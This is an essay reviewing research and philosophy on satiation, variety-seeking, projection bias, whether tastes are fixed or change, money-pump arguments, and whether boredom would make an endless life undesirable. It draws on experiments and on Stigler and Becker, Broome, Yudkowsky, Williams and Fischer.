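Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), in *Which Is Better*, had people choose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. People were more likely to choose a varied pair when they chose both tracks at once than when they chose one at a time, but they liked the less varied pairs most. This supports the view that choosing the extra variety is a mistake.

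### Eating too fast and refusing breaks

In the studies so far, people have mostly expected to tire of things more than they do. But they also make choices that cause them to tire faster than necessary. Redden describes experiments by Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis (2008) in which people tired of a massage more slowly when it included breaks, yet people asked beforehand chose to have no breaks. In a 2013 study by Jeff Galak, Justin Kruger and George Loewenstein, people who ate at their own pace tired of the food faster than those the researchers told to slow down.

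People may refuse breaks because they underestimate satiation and don't expect an uninterrupted massage to become less pleasant. Or they may expect this but underestimate recovery, doubting that a short break would help. We can't tell from their choice alone which explanation is right.

Breaks can make an experience less enjoyable when it is already varied. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) had 106 people listen to nine plays of either their favourite song or a mix of their top three, with no gaps or with a minute between plays. They rated the whole experience from 1 to 9. Gaps raised the average rating for the repeated favourite from 4.65 to 6.21, but lowered it for the mix from 7.44 to 4.33. People spent the gaps watching a progress bar or solving difficult anagrams, so it's not surprising that the gaps spoiled the mix.

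These results suggest that a person should choose less variety when there are gaps. To test whether people do this, Galak and colleagues had 138 students each put together a slideshow of sixteen beach photographs from a set of twelve, with repeats allowed. Some chose all the photographs in advance, and others chose each one just before seeing it. At the end, they rated their enjoyment from −4 to +4.

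| Gap between photographs | Different photographs, chosen in advance | Different photographs, chosen one at a time | Enjoyment, chosen in advance | Enjoyment, chosen one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 30 seconds | 9.8 | 9.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 60 seconds | 9.7 | 8.8 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| 90 seconds | 9.6 | 8.4 | −1.4 | 1.0 |

Students who chose one at a time chose less variety as the gaps grew longer, while those who chose in advance chose about the same amount whatever the gap. Time contraction would produce this pattern, since it causes no error when there is no gap. A similar experiment with classical music gave the same result. The evidence from the photographs is weaker, because even if the gap affected both groups equally, chance would make its effects appear to differ at least this much about one time in ten.

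Excess variety probably doesn't explain all of the difference in enjoyment. With 90-second gaps, the two groups differed by only about one photograph, yet their enjoyment differed by 2.4 points. Choosing the next photograph may have given people something to look forward to during a dull wait.

### Projection bias

Another possible source of error is the state someone is in when she makes a prediction. After a huge dinner, people may announce that they will skip breakfast, and then eat it as usual. In 2003 George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a formula for this tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones too closely, which they called projection bias:

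predicted utility = (1 − *b*) × utility in the future state + *b* × utility in the present state

The number *b* lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a person predicts her future tastes perfectly, and at 1 she assumes they will not change. In between, she predicts the right direction of change but underestimates its size.

Suppose a fresh apple is worth 10 to a woman, but only about 5.2 after five days of eating apples. If *b* is 0.5, on the first day she expects the later apple to be worth 7.6, so she underestimates how much she will tire of apples. After the five days, she makes the reverse mistake and expects an apple after a long break to be worth 7.6, when it will be worth 10 again.

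Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested how present hunger affects choices for the future. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack, such as fruit, a chocolate bar or crisps, to be delivered in a week. Half chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers told 50 people in each group that the snack would arrive just after lunch, and the other 50 that it would arrive in the late afternoon.

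| When choosing | When the snack would arrive | Chose an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 39 of 50 |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 22 of 50 |
| After lunch | Late afternoon | 27 of 50 |
| After lunch | After lunch | 13 of 50 |

People took their future hunger into account, since they chose more unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon than for after lunch. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it would be gone long before the snack arrived. If the number of unhealthy choices is a rough measure of how appealing those snacks seemed, *b* is about 0.46 for people who had just eaten and were choosing for a time when they would be hungry, and 0.35 for hungry people choosing for after lunch. These estimates are crude. The experiment used time of day as a proxy for hunger, and people may also want chocolate in the late afternoon because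 they are tired.

A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. Most people who had picked fruit now switched to an unhealthy snack, while almost nobody switched the other way. Even among those who chose after lunch both times, the number choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 13 to 35. Projection bias can't explain this, because these people were about equally hungry on both occasions. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the appeal of immediate pleasure. A person may know that she will want the chocolate and still order an apple, hoping to make herself eat more healthily.

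Projection bias can be stronger for changes that people don't notice. Owning an object usually makes people value it more, and Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people expect this in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*. Students who had just received a mug wanted $5.96 on average to give it up, while those without one valued it at $4.05. Others had a 50% chance of getting a mug and had to set a selling price in advance. They set it at $4.16, as if owning the mug would hardly change how much they valued it. Loewenstein and Adler estimated the bias at 0.94 on a scale that works like *b*, or 0.84 on a more cautious estimate.

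One suggested reason people don't learn about this effect is that they rarely have to part with something soon after getting it. They may also forget what they used to think of an object and assume they always valued it as they do now. If people forget their old tastes in food and music too, they would have little chance to learn how those tastes change.

### Can one explanation cover both errors?

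Projection bias explains why someone keen on a new purchase doesn't expect to tire of it. Redden cites research by Jing Wang, Nathan Novemsky and Ravi Dhar showing that people underestimate how much they will satiate on products once they own them. Baucells and Sarin argue that projection bias and the tendency to consider each choice separately can together explain the "hedonic treadmill", in which people need more and more new things to stay equally happy.

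But projection bias gives the wrong prediction for the snack experiment. A student who hasn't eaten a Snickers bar lately would expect to want one next week about as much as she does today, so she would choose too little variety. The yogurt experiment is also a problem, because most people predicted that their liking would decline. If they had merely projected their first-day liking onto the last day, they would have predicted no change.

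Time contraction explains the snack choices better, and might also explain why people refuse breaks. Someone who treats a week as if it were a day or two may also treat a one-minute break as if it were a few seconds, too short to restore any pleasure. If so, people choose too much variety and too few breaks because they underestimate recovery. But time contraction doesn't explain why people don't expect to tire of a new television, or why they didn't expect to like the yogurt more.

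People may therefore make different errors depending on what they are thinking about. Someone choosing three snacks in a row, or predicting how much she will like the seventh bowl of yogurt, can hardly avoid thinking about repetition. She expects it to reduce her enjoyment, and overestimates the effect when the servings are small and far apart. Someone looking at a new television thinks about the television rather than the hundredth evening of watching it, and may not consider the effect of repetition at all. This would explain both errors, but the experiments described here did not test it directly, as they could have by reminding buyers of the hundredth evening.

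Later studies support the finding that people choose more variety when they choose in advance, but suggest that it holds only under some conditions. Galak and colleagues reproduced the effect with music and photographs, but only when there were gaps between items. They also expect the effect to disappear when someone has a strong habit or a clear favourite, as when a person who drinks coffee every morning plans her next four Monday breakfasts. O'Brien (2019) adds that people may avoid repeating an experience because they assume they will find nothing new in it, and so miss details they would have enjoyed the second time.

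People are sometimes right to expect that they will tire of something, even with a week between servings. People did not tire of weekly macaroni, but Galak and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which people ate pasta with a curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks and grew considerably tired of it. Someone who chose that sauce for all ten weeks to avoid diversification bias would have been better off with some variety.

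## Has the preference changed, or only the situation?

A woman who has eaten an apple every day for a week wants an orange on the eighth day. We could say that her taste has changed, since last week she preferred apples and now she prefers oranges. We could also say that she has had the same preference all along, and that it ranks whole sequences of fruit. She always preferred seven apples followed by an orange to eight apples in a row, and she has now reached the day for the orange.

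Suppose a woman buys an apple every morning for seven days and an orange on the eighth. If her taste changes, we can describe it with a new ranking of fruits each morning. We can also treat her taste as fixed and use a single ranking of whole sequences of fruit, in which the best sequence that begins with seven apples continues with an orange. Both descriptions predict the same purchase.

The two descriptions can predict different choices if she plans ahead. In the six-day example where a fresh orange was worth only 5, having one orange gave her more enjoyment overall, although she would have enjoyed an apple more on any given day. A ranking of sequences can explain why she chose the orange, which a ranking of today's fruits by enjoyment can't do. Few people plan their fruit this carefully, though, so most purchases won't show which description is right.

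### A taste for music that never changes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made the best-known case for fixed tastes. The Latin means that there is no disputing about tastes, and economists usually took this to mean that an explanation stops once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker thought this was giving up too early, and proposed treating tastes as stable, like the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, they argued, an economist should keep looking for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices that no seller charges.

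Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall put this down to a change in the man. In Stigler and Becker's account, the man wants "appreciation" of music, which he has to produce himself out of time and skill:

utility = *U*(*M*, *Z*)

*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

*S* now = *h*(past *M*, *E*)

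Here *M* is appreciation, *Z* is everything else he consumes, *t* is the time he spends on music, and *E* is his education. *S* is his "consumption capital" for music, a stock of skill that grows as he listens. The function *U* never changes, but he gets more out of each hour of listening as *S* rises.

Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth $20 and at first gives him two units of music appreciation, so each unit costs $10. After a year of concerts, an hour gives him four units, and each costs $5. He consumes more appreciation for the same reason that he would buy more bread if its price halved. The time he spends listening may rise or fall. If he began with 10 units, he was listening for five hours. If the lower price makes him want 30 units, he now listens for seven and a half hours, but if he wants only 15, he listens for less than four. Stigler and Becker conclude that time spent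 on music is more likely to grow if demand responds strongly to price.

*Demand*, a handbook chapter on cultural economics, cites an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. This fits the idea that practice broadens taste. But people who already like music are probably also more likely to take up an instrument, so the survey doesn't show that practice caused the difference.

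The same method works for apples if the stock shrinks with use, although Stigler and Becker introduce a shrinking stock to explain heroin use, not food choices. Suppose each fruit costs a dollar. At first, an apple gives the woman 10 units of enjoyment, at 10 cents a unit, and an orange gives her 8, at 12.5 cents a unit. After several days of apples, an apple gives her only about 5 units, so enjoyment from apples now costs 20 cents a unit and oranges are the better buy, even though her taste for enjoyment hasn't changed.

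Holding tastes fixed appeals to economists because it limits the explanations they can give. A change in taste could explain any purchase, whereas explanations based on prices and incomes must follow rules, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. The approach is useful only to the extent that these rules constrain it, however, and they are hard to apply to a unit of enjoyment, whose price is much harder to observe than the price of an apple.

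### When is an apple two different options?

We can describe the woman's preference as fixed only if we count an apple after a week of apples and an apple after a week of bread as different options. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asks when it is legitimate to split options like this. He discusses a man called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a circle, which most decision theorists consider irrational.

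Maurice replies that staying at home is really two options. Staying at home makes him look like a coward when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. He can then rank four options, with home-instead-of-Rome at the top, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home-instead-of-mountaineering, so his preferences are no longer circular. But anyone with circular preferences can split their options in the same way.

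One of Broome's solutions is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses a similar rule, under which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them.

The apple case passes the test easily, because an apple that a person will enjoy differs from one that she will find dull, and hardly anyone would call it irrational to prefer the first. Wanting apples only after an even number of telephone calls would be harder to defend. Wanting to avoid looking like a coward falls between the two in how easily it can be defended.

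The rule requires someone to decide what it is rational to care about. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that this makes the moderate Humean position unstable. A Humean, named after David Hume, believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations are irrational, such as Maurice's circle. But if she lets people split options freely, no one's preferences will ever count as circular, and if she forbids the telephone-call preference, she is calling a single preference irrational.

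*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean by separating decision theory from the question of whether a choice is described well. On this view, decision theorists assume that the description already includes everything the person cares about, and test only whether her preferences over those options are consistent. This is a fair account of how they work, but someone else still has to do the hard part, which is finding out whether the woman cares about having eaten apples all week.

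The philosopher James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we ask Maurice why he chose as he did. If he chose mountaineering because of how it compares with staying at home, his explanation stands. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational. A sated person usually passes this test, because she can say she is sick of apples. People in the imagined-eating experiment might not, since they found the sweets as palatable as before and probably didn't care about having imagined eating them.

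### If every behaviour fits

If we include the woman's whole past in the description, her history is different every morning, so she chooses only once after each history. We can then assign a value of 1 to the fruit she picks after that history and 0 to the other. This gives a fixed, consistent ranking that fits her choices perfectly. But a ranking built this way would fit just as well if she had tossed a coin every morning, and it can't predict what she will choose tomorrow.

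Critics made this complaint about Stigler and Becker too. Callahan (2001), in a Mises Daily essay, objects that they "define changes in taste out of existence" by relabelling each one as a change in consumption capital. Before their paper was published, a journal editor raised a similar objection in a letter, writing that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to generate "any conceptually refutable hypotheses". Freedman (2016) prints the letter in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes*. Stigler and Becker called their own hypothesis "trivial", since it only meant that economists should apply standard reasoning as widely as they can. They also thought it demanding, because economists could not give up and attribute behaviour to tastes.

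The objection that a fixed ranking can fit any behavior applies equally to the idea that tastes change. If a person's tastes can be anything tomorrow, that idea fits even someone who chooses by tossing a coin, and it predicts nothing. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer changing tastes to a fixed ranking. Either description needs a limit on how the past can affect what a person wants. The models of satiation and habit supply such limits, since each rules out something a person might do.

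| Limit on how the past may matter | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Satiation fades with time away, and nothing else carries over | She picked an apple on the first day, but picks an orange after a month without either |
| Only each fruit's share of past choices matters | She picks an apple after "apple, orange" but an orange after "apple, orange, apple, orange" |
| One more apple never makes the next more attractive | She would pay more for an apple after eating one than before |

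One odd choice wouldn't be enough, because she may be indifferent between the fruits or have learned something in the meantime. But Dolgopolov and colleagues show that a researcher can test their conditions on a finite record of choices. Some of these limits already look false for some goods. Several of the men who tasted drinks for six days came to like what they had disliked at first, which the last row forbids. This is evidence against that limit, but it also shows that observations can contradict it.

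Stigler and Becker call an addiction harmful if use runs down the stock, and beneficial if use builds it up. They argue that use tends to grow in a harmful addiction when demand responds weakly to price, and in a beneficial one when it responds strongly. They therefore predict that a tax would barely reduce use of a harmfully addictive drug but would substantially reduce concert attendance. This prediction can be tested, but they also suggest using the response to price to decide which kind of addiction a person has. An economist who classifies addictions that way can't use the same response to test the theory. She would need separate evidence that the stock had grown or shrunk, such as a measure of how much pleasure each dose gives.

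### Paying to switch back

Paying to switch between apples and oranges can leave a person better off, even though someone who trades back and forth looks easy to exploit. Suppose the woman owns six apples, one for each day, and a grocer will swap one for an orange for a fee that she minds as much as losing a quarter of a point of enjoyment. With the satiation numbers from the earlier six-day table, she swaps on the second and fifth days. She gets about 49.0 points of enjoyment from the fruit, compared with 39.8 from six apples, and the two fees offset only half a point of that gain.

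A participant in the online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* gives a similar example. Someone likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. After a year she has spent about $104 and still has only one shirt, but she has worn the colour she wanted each day.

Things are different if her preferences for a single day are circular. Suppose that for next Monday she prefers a yellow shirt to a red one, green to yellow, and red to green. She trades a ticket for a red shirt for a yellow ticket, trades that for a green one, and then pays $1 to swap the green ticket for the red one. She hasn't worn any of the shirts in the meantime, and she has the same ticket she started with and a dollar less. Philosophers call such a person a money pump.

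She could escape by looking ahead and refusing a trade that leads back to the start. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore describes a scheme that also works on people who look ahead. In the shirt example, she gets up to three offers, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one. The first offer is to pay a small fee and keep her red ticket. If she refuses, she is offered a swap of red for green, and if she refuses that too, a swap of red for yellow.

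She works backwards from the third offer, where she would take yellow because she prefers it to red. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with yellow, and she prefers green, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would then leave her with green. She prefers red to green even after a small fee, so she pays. She knew all three offers in advance and could have kept the red ticket for free by refusing them all.

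Gustafsson holds the person's preferences constant throughout these schemes, so the argument doesn't imply that someone is irrational merely because her tastes change. It doesn't apply to the apple-eater either, because her ranking of sequences isn't circular. Her swaps depend on what she has eaten, not on what she has traded. Satiation wouldn't justify her swaps if she paid to exchange an apple for an orange and back again without taking a bite.

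A participant in another online discussion, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, says that for someone who cares about whole histories, the conclusions of money-pump arguments become "far less interesting and important". This is right about the person who swaps shirts every week, but someone can care about whole histories and still have circular preferences among histories that differ only in which shirt she wears next Monday. The money-pump argument still applies to her as long as the trades don't change what she wants.

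The apple-eater can still lose money if she predicts her tastes badly. In the earlier example of projection bias, she expected an apple on the sixth day to be worth 7.6 to her, when it would be worth about 5.2. Suppose a point of enjoyment is worth a dollar to her. A dealer could sell her the sixth day's apple in advance for $7 and buy it back on the day for $5.50. She would be $1.50 poorer and have no apple. She loses because she has a false belief about her own tastes, which the dealer doesn't share. Gustafsson wouldn't count the loss against her preferences, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality.

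People can also abandon a plan because their preferences change. In *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), the economist Peter Hammond discusses a man who might become an addict. He would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to try it, and would least like to try it and carry on. But once he has tried it, he will prefer to carry on. If he chooses the plan he likes best without asking whether he will stick to it, he ends up with the outcome he liked least, even if nobody cheats him. If he foresees that he will carry on, he never tries the drug.

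We can tell his case from the apple-eater's by asking each of them the same question twice. On Monday we ask her which fruit she would want on Tuesday after eating an apple on Monday, and on Tuesday we ask again. If she foresees her satiation, she says "an orange" both times. We ask the man whether he would want to stop or carry on after trying the drug, and he gives one answer before trying it and another afterward. Adding more history to the options doesn't explain the difference, because both questions already include the same history. Unless he misjudged what the drug would be like, his preference has changed.

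The office workers who ordered fruit for the following week and then switched to chocolate may have changed in the same way, since many switched even though they were about as hungry as before. Stigler and Becker wanted to explain behaviour without such shifts. They doubted that a taste for consumption in 1984 grows as 1984 gets closer, and said they knew of no significant behaviour that this idea had helped explain, but the snack experiment seems to be an example of such behaviour.

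### Wanting to follow one's own tastes

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wants to work out a person's values from her judgements. He calls some preferences conditional, meaning that they depend on facts. For example, a person may want to believe something if there are strong arguments for it. Tastes can be conditional too. In his example, he might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or prefer oranges only if he has been eating apples all week.

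Armstrong points out that asking about such tastes at a single moment can give the wrong answer. Suppose he wants apples today and would want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes he would still want apples. If someone describes tomorrow to him and records his immediate answer, they will record apples. The yogurt experiment suggests this is a realistic worry, since people there could hardly predict how their own liking would change. Armstrong concludes that in practice it is better to assess preferences over a period of time.

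In theory, he says, one moment could still be enough if the person has the right meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. She might want to be able to follow her different tastes at different times. Then she doesn't need to know today whether she will want an apple tomorrow, because she already wants to leave that choice to tomorrow's taste. One reader replied that the wish to follow whims one can't explain is common and strong, and that much of the real inconsistency in people's desires probably lies in such wishes.

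It isn't obvious that people have such meta-preferences. A woman who buys apples one week and oranges the next may have no opinion about her tastes. But a theorist who wants to learn everything she wants from one interview has a reason to suppose that she does. The theorist wouldn't need the meta-preference if she could accurately report what she would want after each history of consumption.

A person who refuses to order a month of lunches in advance may only be guarding against a wrong prediction of what she will want, so her refusal is weak evidence that she cares about following her own tastes. A better test would be to offer her a delivery service that always sends exactly what she would have picked. If she would still pay to pick for herself, she cares about following her own tastes and not only about getting the right lunch. Many people probably would pay something, at least if the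 service covered more than lunch, but this is a guess.

People also don't want to follow all of their tastes. A smoker who is trying to quit doesn't want to act on tomorrow's craving, and the office worker who orders fruit may be hoping to commit herself in advance. The meta-preference "I want whatever I will want at the time" doesn't describe these people accurately, because it doesn't separate the changes in taste they welcome from those they resist. It also brings back the triviality objection, since a person who acts on every whim satisfies it whatever she does.

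### Acquired tastes, addictions and changes of heart

Satiation is easy to reconcile with a fixed ranking because what the woman has already eaten changes what she gets from an apple. Some acquired tastes are similar. A practised opera-goer can follow the plot and tell a good soprano from a poor one, so it makes sense to say she hears more than she used to. We could test her skill without asking whether she likes opera. It is much less clear what skill people acquire by learning to like chili. If the only evidence of their "chili capital" is that they like chili more, that capital doesn't explain why they like it more.

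Delaney and colleagues would say that she always had the taste and has now discovered it. Their theory predicts that people will choose less consistently when they are inexperienced, poor or forgetful, or when the goods are rare. It also predicts that people with long experience will rarely choose something new, but when they do, they are more likely to be pleasantly surprised than disappointed. This is because people who wrongly expect to like a food will eat it and correct their mistake, while those who wrongly expect to dislike it may never find out.

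But discovery can't explain every acquired taste. In this theory, a person may misjudge a food before eating it, but her enjoyment of a given serving never changes. Some of the men in the drinks experiment rated a drink low after tasting it, then rated it higher as the days went on. Unless they had started using the scale differently, they had come to enjoy the drink more. The theory can't explain the apple-eater's growing boredom with apples either, because that is also a change in enjoyment.

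Dolgopolov and colleagues mention an enthusiast who can fully appreciate a great wine only after years of drinking good but lesser ones. Her liking for the great wine depends on her experience of other wines, and one of their axioms rules out this kind of dependence. A modeler could drop the axiom, but would then have to specify which experiences prepare a person for which others.

Stigler and Becker suppose that a heroin user wants euphoria and that each dose reduces the euphoria she gets from later ones. Suppose a dose at first gives her five units and she wants ten, so she takes two doses. Later a dose gives only two units. Because each unit now takes more heroin, she settles for eight, but even that requires four doses. Her use has doubled while her euphoria has fallen. Their account explains her rising doses without any change in her taste for euphoria. If apples came to give someone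 less enjoyment in the same way, she would eat fewer of them, because she could get her enjoyment from oranges instead.

Jon Elster's objection about the ambivalence of addicts applies here too. Stigler and Becker's explanation implies that a user who foresaw the consequences accurately is better off than if someone had stopped her. Yet some addicts, like Hammond's man, said otherwise even before they started. Stigler and Becker can reply that these people forecast badly, and some surely did. But for those who forecast correctly and then changed their minds, no single ranking matches their preferences both before and after.

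Lasting changes of value are also hard to fit into a fixed ranking. The woman who gives up apples because the growers mistreat their pickers may have just found out about the mistreatment. If so, we can say that she always preferred fruit from decent growers and now knows more. But if she knew about it for years and only recently came to care, nothing about what she gets has changed, since the apples taste the same and the pickers' conditions are the same. We could still write down a fixed ranking in which she prefers apples before her change of heart and oranges after it, but the change of heart would be the only difference between the two situations.

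She would also see her past choices differently. A woman who is merely tired of apples doesn't regret the ones she ate on Monday and would choose them again if she could repeat the week, whereas a woman who has come to care about the pickers thinks she should not have bought them.

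## Is variety valued for its own sake?

A pill that prevented satiation and boredom would let someone repeat the best experience she knows forever and enjoy it just as much every time. If she would still lose something by taking it, variety must matter for some reason other than preventing satiation and boredom.

In the six-day example of apples and oranges, the woman did best by eating four apples and two oranges, which gave her about 49 points of enjoyment. With the pill, every apple gives her 10 points and every orange 8, so the same mix would give her 56 points and six apples would give her 60. If she still wants the two oranges, knowing that she would enjoy two more apples by four points more, she values variety for something other than the enjoyment it brings.

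She might also want oranges for their nutrients, or try unfamiliar fruit in case she finds a better one. These are good reasons to want variety, but only as a means to health or discovery. To ask whether she values variety for its own sake, we have to suppose she is well nourished and already knows which fruit she likes best.

People sometimes give up enjoyment for variety, as listeners did in the song experiments. Their choice was a mistake if they only wanted to enjoy themselves, but reasonable if they also valued variety itself. The second explanation doesn't fit the students who chose their snacks in advance as well, since many later wished for less variety.

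### A means that became an end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued in 2009 that the capacity for boredom is among the most important human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. He thought the future would lose most of its value if people lost any one of the three.

On his account, boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore instead of only using what they already knew. People now want novelty even when it serves no further purpose, just as they enjoy sex when they use contraception. A desire's usefulness can explain why people have it without being their reason for acting on it.

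Yudkowsky objects to only some kinds of repetition. He thinks playing the same level of a video game forever would be boring, and that slightly changing the colours wouldn't help. An activity is novel, roughly, if it contains something a person can learn and hasn't already learned. But nobody wants to tire of breathing, even though it teaches them nothing. Yudkowsky therefore exempts low-level activities that have few possible variations and that other activities depend on. He also exempts very general activities, such as thinking, because they contain endless variety. A scientist who got bored with learning from evidence would not improve her life by believing whatever she read on an internet forum instead. He thinks people should look for novelty in activities between these two levels.

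Yudkowsky needs these exemptions because almost anything is repetitive under some description. He imagines a conscious chess program that is never bored, since every game is different, until it can watch its own code running. It then sees the same routine evaluate every position, and the games come to seem like one activity, though they are as varied as before. Maurice's case raised a similar question about when two options count as the same, and Yudkowsky's answer also depends on a judgement about which differences matter.

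An efficient agent need not share this judgement. Yudkowsky describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it puts a lot of effort into looking for better methods, but as it finds fewer improvements, it spends more of its time repeating the best method it has found. He also imagines aliens who, as if they had all taken the pill, play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever made, forever, while unconscious machines search for a better one.

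The example of the paperclip machine shows that an agent can pursue a goal well without wanting novelty for its own sake, but it doesn't show that people do want it that way. To support that claim, Yudkowsky relies mostly on the reader's sense that the aliens are missing something. One reader didn't have that sense, and saw no reason to refuse constant bliss once people had met their obligations to prevent suffering elsewhere.

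### People who are happy to repeat themselves

Another reader doubted that most people want novelty in Yudkowsky's sense. Plenty of people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and when they want something new, such as a car, it may be for status. A third pointed out that some people play Mario Kart, a racing game, thousands of times and still have fun, while others always want the latest long adventure game.

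Yudkowsky replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. Even people with settled habits don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Someone else suggested that a devoted player notices small details that a newcomer would miss, so each race is new to her. One participant objected that if watching the same film again can count as novelty, the word is being used in a sense far from its ordinary one. It also becomes hard to say what would show that a person doesn't want novelty. A better test would be whether such players would mind if every race were identical but just as enjoyable.

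A different reply accepts that people value novelty but denies that this is peculiar to humans. It holds that any agent searching among mostly unknown options will avoid trying the same ones repeatedly, as a bored person does, and that the paperclip machine stops exploring only because Yudkowsky has given it a problem it can exhaust. Yudkowsky later answered that the ideal balance between exploring and exploiting would still lead to a future that people would find worthless, though his critic complained that he gave little argument for this.

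The exploration formula from the restaurant example gives Yudkowsky some support. Suppose two restaurants always serve dinners worth 0.8 and 0.5. A diner who follows the formula will eat at the worse one roughly 80 times in her first thousand dinners, but only about 300 times in her first million. Exploring as a means to better dinners becomes rarer as there is less left to learn. If the restaurants keep changing, though, she has a reason to keep checking them. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether the world will run out of things worth discovering. If it does, an agent that explores only as a means will stop exploring.

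### Three hundred years at the same age

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearably tedious. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, whose father tests an elixir of life on her. After three hundred years without ageing, she finds everything joyless, says that singing and silence are the same in the end, and dies after refusing another dose.

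Williams thought Elina's problem was more basic than fading pleasure. He called a desire "conditional" if a person has it only on the assumption that she will stay alive, as most people desire food or pain relief. He called it "categorical" if it gives her a reason to stay alive, as when she wants to finish a novel or see her children grow up. Elina had no categorical desires left, because everything that could happen to a woman of her character and make sense to her had already happened.

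*The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) sets out Bernard Williams's argument in steps. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she has. She will then either become intolerably bored, in which case she has no reason to go on living, or acquire new desires, in which case her character may have changed so much that her present self has no reason to care about that future. Either way, there is some point beyond which she has no reason now to want to live.

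The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death contrasts Williams, who thinks death is eventually welcome, with Thomas Nagel, who holds that death is an evil whenever it comes.

Whether the pill would help Elina depends on whether pleasure alone can give someone a reason to live. If it can, she could go back to singing and look forward to tomorrow's songs. If she also needs unfinished projects, she might enjoy every song and still have no reason to want another year of them.

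### Pleasures that come back

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer objects that Williams often writes as if an endless life had to consist of a single absorbing activity. Most things would become tedious if a person did nothing else, but an immortal could mix friendship, work, art and food just as mortals do. Williams also says an endless life must contain something that makes boredom "unthinkable". Fischer asks why it should have to meet this standard when people happily accept mortal lives with long boring stretches.

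Fischer's main argument distinguishes two kinds of pleasure. A person wants a "self-exhausting" pleasure only once or a few times. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney to prove she can overcome her fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and never want to climb anything again. A "repeatable" pleasure also satisfies a person fully, but later they want it again. His examples include sex, fine food and, for him, Bach's second partita for solo violin. He describes how André found his favourite dish, goose liver, superbly cooked in a small Swiss town, then stayed three more days and ordered it every evening.

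Fischer grants that people would tire of even goose liver if they ate it at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Repeatable pleasures have to be spaced out, so his reply depends on how well enjoyment recovers in between.

In the simple satiation model, if the woman eats one apple a week, its value settles at about 9.96 and stays there however long she lives, because almost all of her satiation fades between servings. The people who ate macaroni once a week fit this model, but those who grew tired of a weekly pasta with curry sauce don't. Perhaps they needed longer gaps, or perhaps some of their loss of enjoyment was permanent.

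The difference matters greatly in an endless life. Suppose each apple a person eats permanently reduces the value of the next by one ten-thousandth. In a five-week experiment with one apple a week, the value would fall from 10 to 9.996, a change too small to detect. After sixty years of weekly apples it would be about 7.3, and after a thousand years it would be below 0.1. Eating apples once a year would slow the decline but not stop it. No existing study of recovery comes close to ruling out a loss this small.

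This uncertainty is less of a problem for Fischer than for Williams. Williams claims that an endless life must become tedious for creatures like us, so Fischer only has to show that such a life could avoid tedium. The experiments can't show that complete recovery could continue forever, but they give no reason to think it couldn't.

Some pleasures survive repetition better than others. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Thirst returns whatever a person remembers, and it makes water pleasant again, but no bodily need renews the pleasure of Bach in this way. The listeners' enjoyment of a favourite chorus had barely recovered after three weeks, which suggests that music can wear out for a long time. However, they had heard the chorus twenty times in a row,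 and Fischer warns against repeating a pleasure so closely.

Fischer also says that the same pleasure may be repeatable for one person and self-exhausting for another, and the studies of satiation found that some people tire of things faster than others. The philosopher August Gorman concludes from such differences that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy an endless life, but that nobody has good reason to count on being one of them.

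### New novels and forgotten ones

Other defenders of endless life rely on projects that never end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never tire of learning. Pereira and Timmerman describe a proposal about a musician who masters every instrument and then starts inventing new ones. These projects last because they keep supplying new things to do. They may be enough to answer Williams, but defenders who rely on them partly concede that an endless life needs variety. Fischer challenges that idea more directly with his repeatable pleasures, since he expects to enjoy the same partita again.

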